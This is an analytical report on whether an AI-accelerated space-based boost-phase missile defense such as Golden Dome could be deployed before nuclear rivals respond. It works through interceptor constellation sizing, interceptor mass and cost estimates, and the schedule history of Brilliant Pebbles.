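# Could an AI-Accelerated Missile Defense in Orbit Be Built Before Nuclear Rivals Respond?

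## What is being judged

Space-based missile defense is a proposal to destroy long-range nuclear missiles from orbit within minutes of their launch. Thousands of interceptor satellites would circle the Earth at low altitude, each carrying a small rocket and a kill vehicle, which destroys a missile by colliding with it. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) recounts the history of the idea. The US Air Force set up the first program in 1961, the Reagan administration's Strategic Defense Initiative produced a design called Brilliant Pebbles, and President Trump revived the concept in January 2025 as part of a larger missile defense program, Golden Dome.

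Some writers on advanced AI now make a stronger claim, that a state with a large enough lead in AI could put a disarming defense in orbit before its rivals had time to respond. A defense is disarming if, alone or after a first strike, it leaves a rival unable to count on retaliating with nuclear weapons. The claim holds only if the defense would be that effective and could be deployed that quickly.

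### Where a defense can meet a missile

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket with a range above 5,500 kilometers. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) divides its flight into three phases. During the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes for current ICBMs, the motors burn and leave a bright exhaust plume. After the motors stop, the warheads coast through space in the midcourse phase, which takes 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea to the continental United States. The terminal phase begins when the warheads fall back into the atmosphere, at a height of about 100 kilometers, and lasts less than a minute.

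Midcourse gives the defender the most time, and the one system that now defends the continental United States against ICBMs works there. The great difficulty in this phase is decoys, cheap objects that look like warheads. With almost no air to slow the lighter object, a metal-coated balloon and a nuclear warhead released together stay on the same path. A missile can surround its warhead, which is only about a meter long, with many such balloons, or hide the warhead inside one. The defender must then tell the objects apart from a great distance or fire at all of them and risk running out of interceptors. In the terminal phase, air slows light decoys more than the warhead, which makes them easier to tell apart, but so little time is left that an interceptor can protect only the area close around its launcher.

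A defender who attacks in the boost phase faces one large, hot target with its warheads and decoys still aboard, but has little time. Stein and colleagues use an intercept window, which is the missile's burn time minus the delay between its launch and the firing of an interceptor. Suppose a solid-fuel missile burns for 190 seconds and the defender needs 30 seconds to detect the launch, judge it and fire. The interceptor then has 160 seconds. At 4 kilometers per second, the speed that Stein and colleagues consider most feasible, it can cover at most 640 kilometers, and in practice less because it needs time to accelerate. After burnout, the plume goes dark and the post-boost vehicle, the small final stage that carries the warheads, can start to release them.

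Ground launchers can seldom get that close. *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, treats North Korea as the easiest case because it is small and has sea on two sides, but still finds that the intercept points are more than 500 kilometers from any likely base. Russian and Chinese silos are much farther inland. Satellites can get close enough if they are in low orbit, whereas those thousands of kilometers up would start out of range. But a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes while the Earth turns beneath it, so it is only occasionally within reach of a given silo field. The defender therefore needs enough satellites that another arrives as each one leaves. The absentee ratio is the number of interceptor satellites that must be in orbit for one to be within reach of a given launch site at any moment. Satellites in low orbit also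 gradually lose altitude. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which TWZ quotes in *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, expects each one to need replacing about every five years.

### What the defense would have to undo

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already been attacked. When two rivals can both count on one, neither can start a nuclear war without expecting its own destruction. Strategists call this condition mutual assured destruction, and *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) credits its logic with a central part in keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. The condition took hold in the 1960s because, as Lieber and Press (2016) explain, each superpower had spread a huge arsenal over several kinds of delivery system, and the guidance systems of the day could not hit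 so many targets reliably. Any attempt to disarm the other side would have left that side with plenty of weapons for retaliation.

A rival needs only a few surviving weapons to deter. The American Physical Society estimates that one warhead over a major city could kill a million people. The society's physicists conclude from this that a defense against nuclear ICBMs gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, but starts to affect the arms race immediately.

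Some also dispute whether mutual vulnerability is worth preserving. In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, Peters (2026) argues that the United States should abandon it because any two of three nuclear peers could combine to gain first-strike superiority over the third. That is a reason to want a better defense, but it doesn't establish whether anyone could build a disarming one in time.

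### Three aims for one defense

People who argue about missile defense often have different jobs in mind for it. The most modest is to stop a few missiles, from North Korea or an accidental launch. Golden Dome's first stage fits this job. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) says its priorities are defending against attacks by rogue states and surprise attacks on the national leadership. The most ambitious job is to stop a full attack by Russia or China. Trump's order of January 2025 asked for a defense against "peer" adversaries, but the CBO concluded that even a $1.2 trillion system would not be an impenetrable shield against an all-out attack, as The Washington Times (2026) reported.

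The remaining job is to stop whatever survives a first strike. Here the attacker destroys most of the rival's weapons on the ground and at sea, and the defense has to deal only with the rest. A simple product shows how much this changes:

warheads that arrive = N × (1 − s) × (1 − d)

The number of warheads that get through depends on how many the rival owns, what share a first strike destroys, and what share of the rest the defense stops. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts China's arsenal at roughly 600 warheads. If a rival launched all 600, a defense that stops 90 percent would let 60 through. If a first strike had already destroyed 95 percent of the arsenal, the same defense would face 30 warheads and let three through. Without a first strike, the defense would have to stop 99.5 percent to let only three through.

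The constellation can also be smaller, because its size depends heavily on how many missiles are launched together from one area. Scoles (2026), in *How Golden Dome’s space-based missile interceptors would work*, reports one analyst's estimate of about 1,900 interceptors to stop a single missile and the CBO's figure of 7,800 for a salvo of ten. Stein and colleagues reach tens of thousands for some of their cases against China's silo fields. Stopping scattered survivors of a first strike that fire one at a time would take a number nearer the low end, which makes intercepting only the survivors the cheapest route to a disarming defense. Missile submarines are the exception. If the first strike misses even one, it can fire a dense salvo from a single patch of ocean, which the small constellation may fail to stop. A smaller constellation therefore depends on a first strike that finds nearly everything.

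Rivals also have most reason to fear this use of missile defense, since it is combined with an attack on them. Lieber and Press (2006), in *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, argued that a large attack could easily overwhelm American missile defenses, but that the defenses would still be valuable because a country that had just suffered a first strike would have few warheads and decoys left to send. China and Russia describe the danger in almost the same way in the *Joint Statement by the People’s Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2025), which describes a first strike followed by defenses that would "repel a radically weakened retaliatory strike". The two governments renewed their objection to Golden Dome in May 2026, as The Standard reported in *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026).

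Both governments benefit from portraying American plans as threatening, but geography supports them on this point. The northern edge of North Korea lies at 42.9 degrees north, and the northernmost of China's new silo fields, at Hami, reaches 42.45 degrees. According to Stein and colleagues, a constellation covers everything up to its latitude limit about equally well. Satellites that the United States launched against North Korea would therefore pass over all three new Chinese fields, whatever assurances it gave about their purpose. Covering Russia's heavy missiles, which are farther north, would require different orbits.

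### The AI claim, premise by premise

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the claim in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that in an industrial explosion, "robot factories could churn out thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile." This can happen only if several premises hold.

He begins with a lead in superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best human experts. He thinks a lead of one to three years would be decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improves fast enough. The leader would then turn its AI to military research, where billions of automated scientists and engineers could make a century of progress in less than a decade. His main illustration is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest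 army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 of its own people. The war is good evidence of how much a technological lead helps against tanks, but poor evidence of how much it would help against nuclear weapons. The coalition could leave hundreds of tanks intact and still win, whereas a handful of surviving missiles could destroy several of the victor's cities.

Production would accelerate next. Once robots can do all physical labor, factories can build more robots and more factories, and Aschenbrenner thinks growth could plausibly reach tens of percent a year. He imagines millions of interceptors. China's three new silo fields hold 320 silos, so two thousand interceptors for each would make 640,000. The largest satellite constellation, SpaceX's Starlink internet network, has a little over 10,000 satellites. Aschenbrenner does not specify that his interceptors would be in orbit, and a defender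 who kept them on the ground would again have to deal with decoys.

His last premise is that better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers for a first strike and would also improve the defense itself. As evidence for the defense, he cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 and the widely repeated figure that 99 percent of some 300 missiles were intercepted. The American Physical Society challenges that figure, noting that most of the weapons were slow drones and cruise missiles. Of about 120 ballistic missiles, half failed on their own, and the defenders stopped perhaps 60 to 80 percent of the rest, after Iran had given advance warning. ICBM warheads travel more than twice as fast and fly above the atmosphere, where light decoys work.

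Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical frictions would slow things down, but argues that a decisive advantage doesn't require godlike advances. In a footnote, he writes that states that see a rival approaching an impenetrable missile defense will have a strong incentive to disable the rival's AI data centers before the advantage becomes permanent.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, offers a more recent and more modest version, which explicitly places tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop the missiles that survive a first strike. He relies on AI that automates office work rather than on robots. Design, testing and compliance make up much of the price of aerospace hardware, so he expects automating them to cut military costs as much as tenfold by the mid-2030s. That would turn the cost-exchange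 ratio, the amount a defender must spend to offset each dollar the attacker spends, in the defender's favor. In his example, an interceptor falls from $10 million to $100,000 while a missile still costs $1 million. But the example assumes one interceptor per missile, and a defender needs many more because of absenteeism, the fact that most satellites are out of range at any given moment. The CBO's constellation has 780 satellites for each missile in the salvo, which would cost $78 million per missile even at $100,000 per satellite.

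### A race between two clocks

Whether AI makes interceptors cheap or plentiful, the claim also depends on order. It holds only if

build time < notice time + decision time + response time

This report compares the defender's build time with the rival's response time. Build time runs from the decision to deploy until the constellation gives working coverage. Response time covers noticing the build-up, choosing a reply and waiting for that reply to take effect. The rival only has to make retaliation likely enough again that no sensible leader would gamble on the shield. It can do so with more missiles, different missiles or attacks on the satellites, without matching the defender satellite for satellite.

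A rival may begin its response before the defender has decided to build anything. The American Physical Society notes that because major weapons take a decade or more to develop, military planners look some 20 years ahead and tend to assume the worst. China's record should make forecasters cautious. In 2006, Lieber and Press counted 18 Chinese ICBMs and thought China was unlikely to have a survivable deterrent within a decade, but in 2021 analysts found China's missile silo fields.

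Much also depends on who the rival is. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers American success against China unlikely, because China has its own AI industry and could use it to respond. Russia has almost no AI industry, and the author expects its position to erode over time. He or she expects the smaller nuclear powers to be even easier to disarm than Russia.

Space-based interceptors were not yet operational in August 2026, Scoles reported. According to the Arms Control Association, the American contractors had passed only ground tests by October, flight tests were to begin in 2027, and a second stage of Golden Dome was planned for 2035. The Pentagon had not committed to production. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, told Congress in April that it would not produce boost-phase interceptors unless they proved affordable and scalable, DefenseScoop (2026) reported.

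To judge the claim from that starting point, one has to answer these questions, in this order:

1. How many interceptors must be in orbit to stop a given number of missiles?
2. How long did comparable programs take, and what does their record imply for the official schedule?
3. How fast could industry build, launch and replace the satellites?
4. How much of that time could AI remove?
5. How fast could a rival add missiles, warheads and decoys?
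6. Which missiles and routes avoid boost-phase interception altogether?
7. How well would the constellation survive an attack on it?
8. What changes when both sides use AI?
9. Would a rival notice the build-up in time?
10. Would it strike before the defense was finished?
11. How sure would a leader have to be before relying on the result?

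## Working out how many interceptors are needed

To size the constellation, the defender calculates how much of the Earth one satellite can cover, and then how many satellites are needed to keep enough of them near the missiles at all times. In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published a formula for this as part of their case for Brilliant Pebbles, and Stein and colleagues use it to size Golden Dome.

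### Deriving the absentee ratio

If an interceptor flies at speed v for the whole intercept window W, it covers a distance of v × W. Any satellite within that distance of a launch site can reach a missile launched from it. When the missiles stand in a field of radius r, satellites slightly farther out can still reach the nearest silos. The formula therefore counts every satellite inside a circle with this area:

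π × (vW + r)²

An orbit that goes as far north as latitude L also goes equally far south, so the constellation as a whole spreads over a band centered on the equator. The area of that band is

4πR² × sin L

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometers. Canavan and Teller call sin L the "z" factor. It equals 1 for a constellation that covers the whole globe and about 0.67 for one that stops at the latitude of China's northernmost silo field.

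If the satellites spread out evenly over the band, the share within reach of the field is the first area divided by the second. The absentee ratio is the inverse of that share:

absentee ratio = z × 4R² ÷ (vW + r)²

A defender who wants one interceptor within reach for each of M missiles launched together multiplies the ratio by M:

satellites needed = M × z × 4R² ÷ (vW + r)²

Twice as many missiles require twice as many satellites, but half the reach requires four times as many, because the formula squares the reach.

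Stein and colleagues' North Korean example is a check on the formula. Four mobile launchers fire from an area 0.15 kilometers in radius, and the defended band ends at 42.9 degrees north. The missiles burn for a hypothetical 100 seconds. Interceptors leave after 30 seconds and fly at 4 kilometers per second, so they can travel 280 kilometers in the remaining 70 seconds. The formula gives about 1,400 satellites per missile and 5,600 for all four, which fits the published figure of over 5,000. It also fits the paper's range for China, from several thousand satellites in the best case to hundreds of thousands in the worst.

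### The Hami silo field

Hami, the northernmost of China's new silo fields, has 110 silos within a radius of about 25 kilometers. The Pentagon expects the new silos to hold solid-fuel missiles of the DF-31 class, which Stein and colleagues think burn for around 190 seconds. With a 30-second release time, a 4 km/s interceptor can cover 640 kilometers in its 160-second window, as in the earlier example. The absentee ratio is then

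0.675 × 4 × 6,371² ÷ (640 + 25)² ≈ 248

The defender needs about 250 satellites in orbit for each missile at Hami, or about 27,000 for the whole field. That is more than two and a half times as many as Starlink has. Each missile that China adds there raises the requirement by about 250. These numbers assume that every silo holds a missile, that China launches them all together and that every interceptor hits.

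The table shows how the result changes with a faster-burning missile, a faster interceptor and a second shot at each missile.

| Burn time | Interceptor speed | Satellites per missile | All of Hami, one shot each | All of Hami, two shots each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 s | 4 km/s | 248 | 27,000 | 55,000 |
| 190 s | 8 km/s | 64 | 7,100 | 14,000 |
| 100 s | 4 km/s | 1,178 | 130,000 | 259,000 |
| 100 s | 8 km/s | 320 | 35,000 | 70,000 |

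Burn time has the largest effect, and the rival controls it through its missile design. It also explains much of the optimism of 1990. Canavan and Teller gave the defender about 600 seconds to stop a Soviet SS-18, a heavy missile with up to ten warheads. Stein and colleagues calculate that the SS-18 burns for only 245 to 264 seconds, based on data on a space launcher built from the same rocket. The post-boost vehicle releases warheads during the rest of the 600 seconds, so an interceptor that arrives at 595 seconds is too late to stop nine of the ten. For a 6 km/s interceptor with a 30-second release time, the longer deadline lowers the requirement at Russia's SS-18 fields from about 74 satellites per missile to about 11.

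A second shot at each missile guards against a miss by the first. If each interceptor hits 80 percent of the time, 22 of Hami's 110 missiles get through with one shot at each, and about four get through with two. To bring the expected number below one, the defender needs three shots at each missile and about 82,000 satellites. These figures assume that misses are independent. The American Physical Society points out that extra interceptors don't help when the failures come from a shared design flaw.

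### Two fields that fire together

Stein and colleagues size the constellation for the densest field, reasoning that it will then cover every other area at least as well. This rule underestimates how many satellites China's fields require. Hami has the most silos per square kilometer, but Yumen has more silos in total, with 120 within a radius of about 30 kilometers. On the same assumptions, Yumen alone needs about 29,000 satellites.

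A bigger difficulty is that Hami and Yumen are only about 400 kilometers apart and each interceptor can travel 640, so many of the satellites within reach of one field are also within reach of the other. Each satellite can fire only once. The two circles of coverage overlap by about 62 percent, so together they cover only 1.38 times the area of one. A constellation of 27,000 would have about 150 interceptors within reach of at least one of the fields. If both fields fired together, those 150 would face 230 missiles, and about 80 missiles would get through even if every interceptor hit. Covering both fields at once takes about 41,000 satellites, about 50 percent more than the rule suggests. China's third new field is much farther east, so mostly different satellites would cover it.

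### How much faster decisions would help

Better software might let the defender fire sooner, which is one way AI could directly reduce the number of satellites needed, but the gain is limited. Cutting the release time at Hami from 30 seconds to 15 lowers the requirement from 27,000 to about 23,000. Even firing at the instant of launch, which is impossible, would leave it near 20,000.

The actual release time may well be longer than 30 seconds. According to Wright's *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026), early-warning satellites cannot reliably detect a solid-fuel missile until about 30 seconds after launch, when it has climbed to about 7 kilometers. The defender then has to track it for roughly another 15 seconds to estimate where an interceptor could meet it. Wright therefore takes 45 seconds as the earliest possible firing time, or 75 seconds if someone has 30 seconds to decide whether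 to fire. For Hami, a 75-second release time would require about 51,000 satellites.

Booz Allen Hamilton, a defense consultancy that has proposed its own constellation, appeared to argue that AI tracking would allow much earlier firing. Wright doubts that this would help. The missile moves less than 10 kilometers between 30 and 45 seconds after launch, which reveals little about where it is going. An interceptor fired on such a poor estimate must carry more fuel to correct its course, which makes it heavier. By 75 seconds the first stage has burned out, which lets the defender identify the type of missile. The American Physical Society is a little more open to the idea. It accepts that distributed sensors and machine learning might give the defender more time but says that nobody has yet measured how much.

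Early firing also raises the risk of hitting the wrong rocket. Stein and colleagues warn that a 15-second release time leaves practically no time to decide and could lead the system to attack a peaceful space launch.

### Why faster interceptors don't solve the problem

A faster interceptor covers more ground, so the defender needs fewer of them. But each one needs a much larger rocket. Wright builds up the mass of a satellite piece by piece. The kill vehicle, with its sensors, thrusters and electronics, weighs about 30 kilograms when empty. To hit a missile that is accelerating and perhaps swerving, it must be able to change its own velocity by 2.5 km/s, and the fuel and tanks for this bring it to about 95 kilograms. A booster then has to push all of that out of orbit toward the missile. For a two-stage booster, Wright's equations give

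interceptor mass = 95 kg ÷ (1.1 × e^(−v ÷ 5.5) − 0.1)²

where v is the interceptor's speed in km/s. The 5.5 is twice the speed of the booster's exhaust, and the 1.1 and 0.1 account for the weight of its casing. The satellite bus, which powers and shields the interceptor in orbit and stays behind when it fires, adds another 40 percent.

Mass rises steeply with speed. Wright's own cases range from 500 kilograms at 3.2 km/s to 855 at 4.4, 2,490 at 6.6 and nearly 20 tons at 9.9. Applied to Hami, with a burn time of 190 seconds and one shot at each missile, the equation gives these totals:

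| Interceptor speed | Distance covered in 160 s | Satellites | Mass of each | Total mass in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km/s | 640 km | 27,000 | 0.7 tons | 19,000 tons |
| 6 km/s | 960 km | 12,400 | 1.8 tons | 23,000 tons |
| 8 km/s | 1,280 km | 7,100 | 5.4 tons | 38,000 tons |

Doubling the interceptors' speed from 4 to 8 km/s cuts the number of satellites by almost three quarters but doubles the mass the defender must launch. Stein and colleagues likewise find that the 8 km/s constellation is the smallest and most expensive in all their scenarios. They estimate that a 6 km/s constellation would cost slightly less than a 4 km/s one, but only because they price every interceptor at $1.3 million regardless of speed, a figure they call unlikely to be achieved. The American Physical Society uses 4 km/s because an earlier study found that this speed minimized the system's total mass.

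### The case for small satellites

Some in industry have proposed far smaller constellations. The Washington Times (2025) reported on a panel that thought 500 to 1,000 small satellites could both track and intercept ballistic missiles. Under the Hami assumptions, 1,000 satellites would put four interceptors within reach of the field, and they would need to weigh about 700 kilograms each.

Booz Allen's proposal, Brilliant Swarms, calls for 2,000 satellites of 40 to 80 kilograms each, to be deployed for $25 billion. They would fly in 20 orbits, with 20 groups of five satellites in each. Wright notes that the fueled kill vehicle alone would weigh more than Booz Allen's figure for the whole satellite.

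Grouping the satellites in fives leaves wide gaps between the groups, so Wright calculates that each interceptor would have to reach 950 kilometers to the side. He assumes that the missile burns for 180 seconds and that the interceptor must strike it 5 seconds before burnout. If the decision to fire takes 30 seconds, the interceptor has 100 seconds to reach the missile. Even if it accelerated the whole way at the 15 g Wright assumes (15 times the acceleration of gravity at the Earth's surface), it would cover only about 735 kilometers. With no decision time, it could reach the missile, but it would need a speed of 9.9 km/s, and a satellite with an interceptor that fast would weigh nearly 20 tons.

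Spacing the 2,000 satellites evenly along their orbits works better, because each has to cover a radius of only about 500 kilometers. Each satellite would need a mass of 2,490 kilograms with 30 seconds of decision time, or 855 kilograms with none. But over much of the sky only one interceptor would be within reach, so two missiles launched together could defeat the defense. Putting five satellites at every position would bring the total to 10,000.

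Wright also tests a compromise, a satellite of 240 kilograms, three times the heaviest that Booz Allen described. Its interceptor could cover a radius of about 150 kilometers if fired with no time allowed for a decision, and 2,000 such satellites would cover 23 percent of the sky at 45 degrees latitude. Satellites follow predictable paths, so a rival could track them and launch through the gaps, which means that covering 23 percent of the sky is not the same as stopping 23 percent of an attack. Closing the gaps would take about 14,000 satellites, and even then most places would have only one interceptor within reach.

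Wright assumes that the interceptors must also find targets that have stopped burning, as Booz Allen promised they would, which requires an extra sensor. Leaving it out would make the sensors about 3 kilograms lighter, but the satellite would still weigh far more than 80 kilograms because most of its weight is fuel.

### The official estimate

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) published the most detailed government estimate in May 2026, and TWZ quotes it at length. The 7,800 satellites in the CBO's design are meant to allow two shots at each of ten ICBMs launched almost simultaneously by a regional adversary. The satellites cost an average of $22 million each and last five years, so the defender would have to buy roughly 30,000 of them to keep 7,800 in orbit for 20 years. Buying and launching them would cost $723 billion and operating them another $20 billion, for a total of $743 billion.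 The CBO assumed a low launch price of $500 per kilogram, which made launch less than 5 percent of the total, so any large saving would have to come from making the satellites more cheaply.

The CBO estimates that a whole national missile defense system would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with interceptors accounting for about 60 percent. Without them, the cost falls to $448 billion, as Defense One (2026) reported. The CBO's earlier estimates were for much smaller constellations and ranged from $264 billion for 1,300 interceptors to $831 billion for 2,000, according to C4ISRNET's *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025). They drew on studies from 2004 and 2012, and the 2012 study considered an attack by a single missile.

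The CBO's estimate of 7,800 satellites for ten missiles largely agrees with the estimate of 27,000 for Hami. The CBO wants 20 interceptors within reach at once, so its absentee ratio is 7,800 ÷ 20, or 390. Its satellites fly in near-polar orbits, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026), so they pass over every latitude, which makes z about 1. For a compact launch site and the same 640-kilometer reach, the formula then gives 396. The match is this close partly by luck, because the CBO probably made different assumptions about timing. Stein and colleagues infer from their own modeling that it used a release time of about 15 seconds. Still, most of the gap between the two totals comes from the size of the attack. Scaled up to Hami's 110 missiles with two shots at each, the CBO's constellation would have about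 86,000 satellites.

### The physicists' estimates

The American Physical Society has studied the problem twice. Its first study, *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems* (Barton, Falcone and colleagues, 2004), concluded that a defense against a single ICBM would need a thousand or more interceptors. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) put the study's figure for one solid-fuel missile from North Korea at 1,600 interceptors with a total mass of 2,000 metric tons.

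The society's 2025 report repeats the analysis for two real North Korean missiles. The older Hwasong-15 uses liquid fuel and burns for 289 seconds, while the newer Hwasong-18 uses solid fuel and burns for about 170. The interceptors fly at 4 km/s, and the defender fires one at each missile.

| Attack | Satellites with no decision time | Satellites with 30 s to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
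| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Stopping a solid-fuel missile takes at least four times as many interceptors as stopping a liquid-fuel one. Taking 30 seconds to decide whether to fire increases the number needed against one liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 by about a quarter, but more than doubles the number needed against one Hwasong-18, which is faster and uses solid fuel.

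Both studies find that stopping one solid-fuel missile requires 1,600 interceptors, but the total mass falls from 2,000 tons in the earlier study to about 1,000 in the later one because electronics and sensors became lighter over two decades. The number stayed the same because it depends on geometry and time. AI that improved the design and manufacture of satellites would probably have the same kind of effect, making each one lighter or cheaper without greatly reducing how many the defender needs.

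The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the studies share people and assumptions. Frederick Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, co-chaired the first study and chaired the second. In a later talk, *The "Golden Dome"*, Lamb (2026) put the number of interceptors needed at 4,000 for one solid-fuel missile and 40,000 for ten, again with 30 seconds to decide. Wright takes his firing times and the kill vehicle's 2.5 km/s from the same body of work. The CBO and Stein and colleagues provide a more independent check.

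### Why the estimates differ

The American Physical Society estimates that stopping one Hwasong-18 would take 1,600 satellites, whereas the Hami calculation gives only about 250 per missile. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about time. The society assumes that the defender fires 45 seconds after the missile's launch and must hit it by 165 seconds, which leaves 120 seconds instead of 160. It also assumes that the interceptor accelerates at an average of 10 g, whereas Stein and colleagues assume that it moves at full speed from the start. With both changes, the interceptor's reach falls from 640 kilometers to about 400. For the society's orbits, which reach 45 degrees north and south, the formula then gives about 720 satellites.

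That is still less than half of 1,600. Most of the remaining difference arises because the formula puts one interceptor within reach on average, so at some moments there will be two and at others none. The society requires at least one at every moment. A defender facing a single missile needs that guarantee because the attacker chooses when to launch, so the circles of coverage must overlap until no gaps remain. For a reach of 500 kilometers, the formula gives about 650 satellites worldwide, but Wright's evenly spaced constellation uses 2,000, partly to close such gaps and partly because its near-polar orbits crowd together near the poles, where satellites are least useful.

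The difference between the average and the guarantee matters less for a large salvo, because when 110 interceptors should be within reach on average, the actual number will seldom be very far below that. The society multiplies its figure for one missile by ten to get its figure for ten, which probably overstates the need, since a denser constellation also has smaller gaps. So although the average is too low for one missile, multiplying the guaranteed figure by a hundred gives too high a number for a hundred missiles.

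### Which assumptions favor the defender

Most of the simplifications make the defender's job look easier than it is. The formula assumes that interceptors reach full speed instantly, but at 15 g, a 4 km/s interceptor loses about 54 kilometers of reach while accelerating. Correcting for this raises the Hami figure from 27,000 to 32,000, and the requirement against a missile that burns for 100 seconds from 130,000 to 192,000. The formula also overstates coverage by adding the full radius of the silo field to the interceptor's reach, because a satellite at the edge of the larger circle can reach only the nearest silos. It spreads the satellites over the Earth's surface, but the sphere they occupy at an altitude of 300 kilometers has about 10 percent more area.

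Counting the full burn time may also overstate how long the defender has, because a missile doesn't need to finish its burn to reach the United States. Lamb calculates that one launched from the nearest Russian base could hit Seattle after boosting for 150 seconds. Barton and colleagues found that a missile may reach the speed it needs up to 40 seconds before its normal burnout. The interception also takes place hundreds of kilometers from the silo. A Chinese missile aimed at the United States flies north, so the satellites have to cover latitudes somewhat north of Hami, which adds perhaps 7 percent to the number of interceptors needed.

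The first American Physical Society study favored the defense in other ways. According to *Boost-phase defense against intercontinental ballistic missiles*, an article by its members in Physics Today, the study assumed that the attacker had missile technology from the early 1960s and that the defender had any technology that could begin to be deployed ten years later. It also left out reliability, communications and the task of assigning many interceptors to many missiles at once.

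The assumption that satellites spread evenly over their latitude band overstates how many the defender needs. Satellites spend more time near the band's northern and southern edges, and a defender could choose orbits that put those edges close to where he expects to intercept the missiles. The American Physical Society thinks this might halve the constellation in principle, but it expects a smaller reduction in practice because missiles aimed at different American cities cross different latitudes and the defender cannot know the targets in advance.

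With these corrections combined, covering Hami takes about 43,000 satellites if the defender fires at 45 seconds and the interceptors accelerate at 15 g and hit 5 seconds before burnout. If the defender takes 30 seconds to decide, it takes about 72,000. If well-chosen orbits save the full half, the range falls to between 21,000 and 36,000. The simple estimate of 27,000 is therefore reasonable for one shot at each missile in one field, but taking a second shot or covering Yumen as well would require considerably more. Similarly, Defense One says a shield against any number of missiles from anywhere would take tens or hundreds of thousands of satellites.

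### Salvos and stragglers

All of these large numbers assume that the missiles launch almost together. The American Physical Society estimates that as the satellites move, they restore coverage over a launch area in about 200 seconds. If a defender could be sure that launches would always come at least 200 seconds apart, a constellation sized for one missile could stop ten, because a fresh interceptor would arrive in time for each.

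Suppose ten solid-fuel missiles in one region survive a first strike. If their crews fire one at a time over half an hour or more, the society's figures imply that 1,600 to 3,600 satellites could take one shot at each missile. If the crews fire together, 16,000 to 36,000 satellites would be needed. By the simpler average, taking two shots at each of ten missiles at Hami would require about 5,000.

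The defender cannot count on the favorable case, in which the rival's surviving missiles launch at scattered times. A first strike would probably destroy command posts and communications, which makes scattered launches more likely, but a rival that had watched the constellation go up would have had years to prepare. It could, for example, order surviving crews to wait until a fixed time and then launch together. They would only need to fire within about three minutes of one another.

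## Checking the schedule against earlier programs

No country has an interceptor satellite in service yet, so every date for a constellation is a prediction. One way to test these predictions is to look at what happened to similar programs instead of at the plan itself. Forecasters call this the outside view.

The forecaster first has to pin down the milestone, because "first deployment" and "completion" can be many years apart. He or she then collects programs that promised something similar, including those that governments cancelled, since a list of finished programs leaves out the worst cases. The delays in those programs suggest how far to stretch the new promise:

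expected duration = promised duration × (actual ÷ promised duration in similar programs)

The last step is to ask whether the causes of the delays in earlier programs still apply, because AI might remove some of those causes but not others.

### Brilliant Pebbles from 1987 to 1993

The closest precedent is Brilliant Pebbles, which began as a fix for an earlier design. In September 1987 the Reagan administration approved a first phase of its Strategic Defense Initiative that housed interceptors in large "garage" satellites, with about ten in each. One Soviet anti-satellite weapon could have destroyed a garage and all its interceptors. By April 1988 the estimated cost of the whole phase had risen from $40–60 billion to $75–100 billion.

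*The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* (Baucom, 2004) describes the alternative that Lowell Wood, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, proposed in 1987. Each interceptor would orbit alone, with its own sensors and computer, and would use mostly commercial electronics. In March 1988 Wood said that an effective interceptor could weigh as little as 1.5 to 2.5 kilograms and that mass production could cut its price to $100,000. He thought 7,000 would be a reasonable number, and that the worst imaginable attack might require 100,000, which would still cost only $10 billion at that price.

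These figures soon grew. By May 1989 estimates ranged from $250,000 to $1 million per pebble, and the vehicle that Livermore built for a 1992 flight test weighed 30 kilograms. Henry Cooper, who ran the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) from 1990, later put the expected cost of 1,000 pebbles at $11 billion in 1991 dollars. That is $11 million for each position in orbit, more than a hundred times Wood's price, although that figure also covers launch, 20 years of operation and one replacement.

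The dates moved too:

| Date | What officials expected |
|---|---|
| February 1989 | First deployment within five years, so by early 1994 |
| March 1989 | Production of strategic defense weapons from 1994–95, if approved |
| July 1990 | A decision on full-scale development in 1994–95, two years later than planned |
| May 1991 | Prototype contracts to end in July 1995 |
| December 1991 | Prototype contracts to end in January 1997 |
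| January 1993 | Contracts to end in January 2000, now only for a technology demonstration |
| December 1993 | Work stops |

General James Abrahamson, who held the job two directors before Cooper, made the first promise in a report he wrote as he retired. Aviation Week (1989) reported the production plan a month later. The 1990 entry comes from *Stable Design and Adequate Testing Must Precede Decision to Deploy* (1990), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The contract dates are in the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Brilliant Pebbles Program* (1994). In the 20 months between May 1991 and January 1993, the end of the prototype phase moved 54 months further away.

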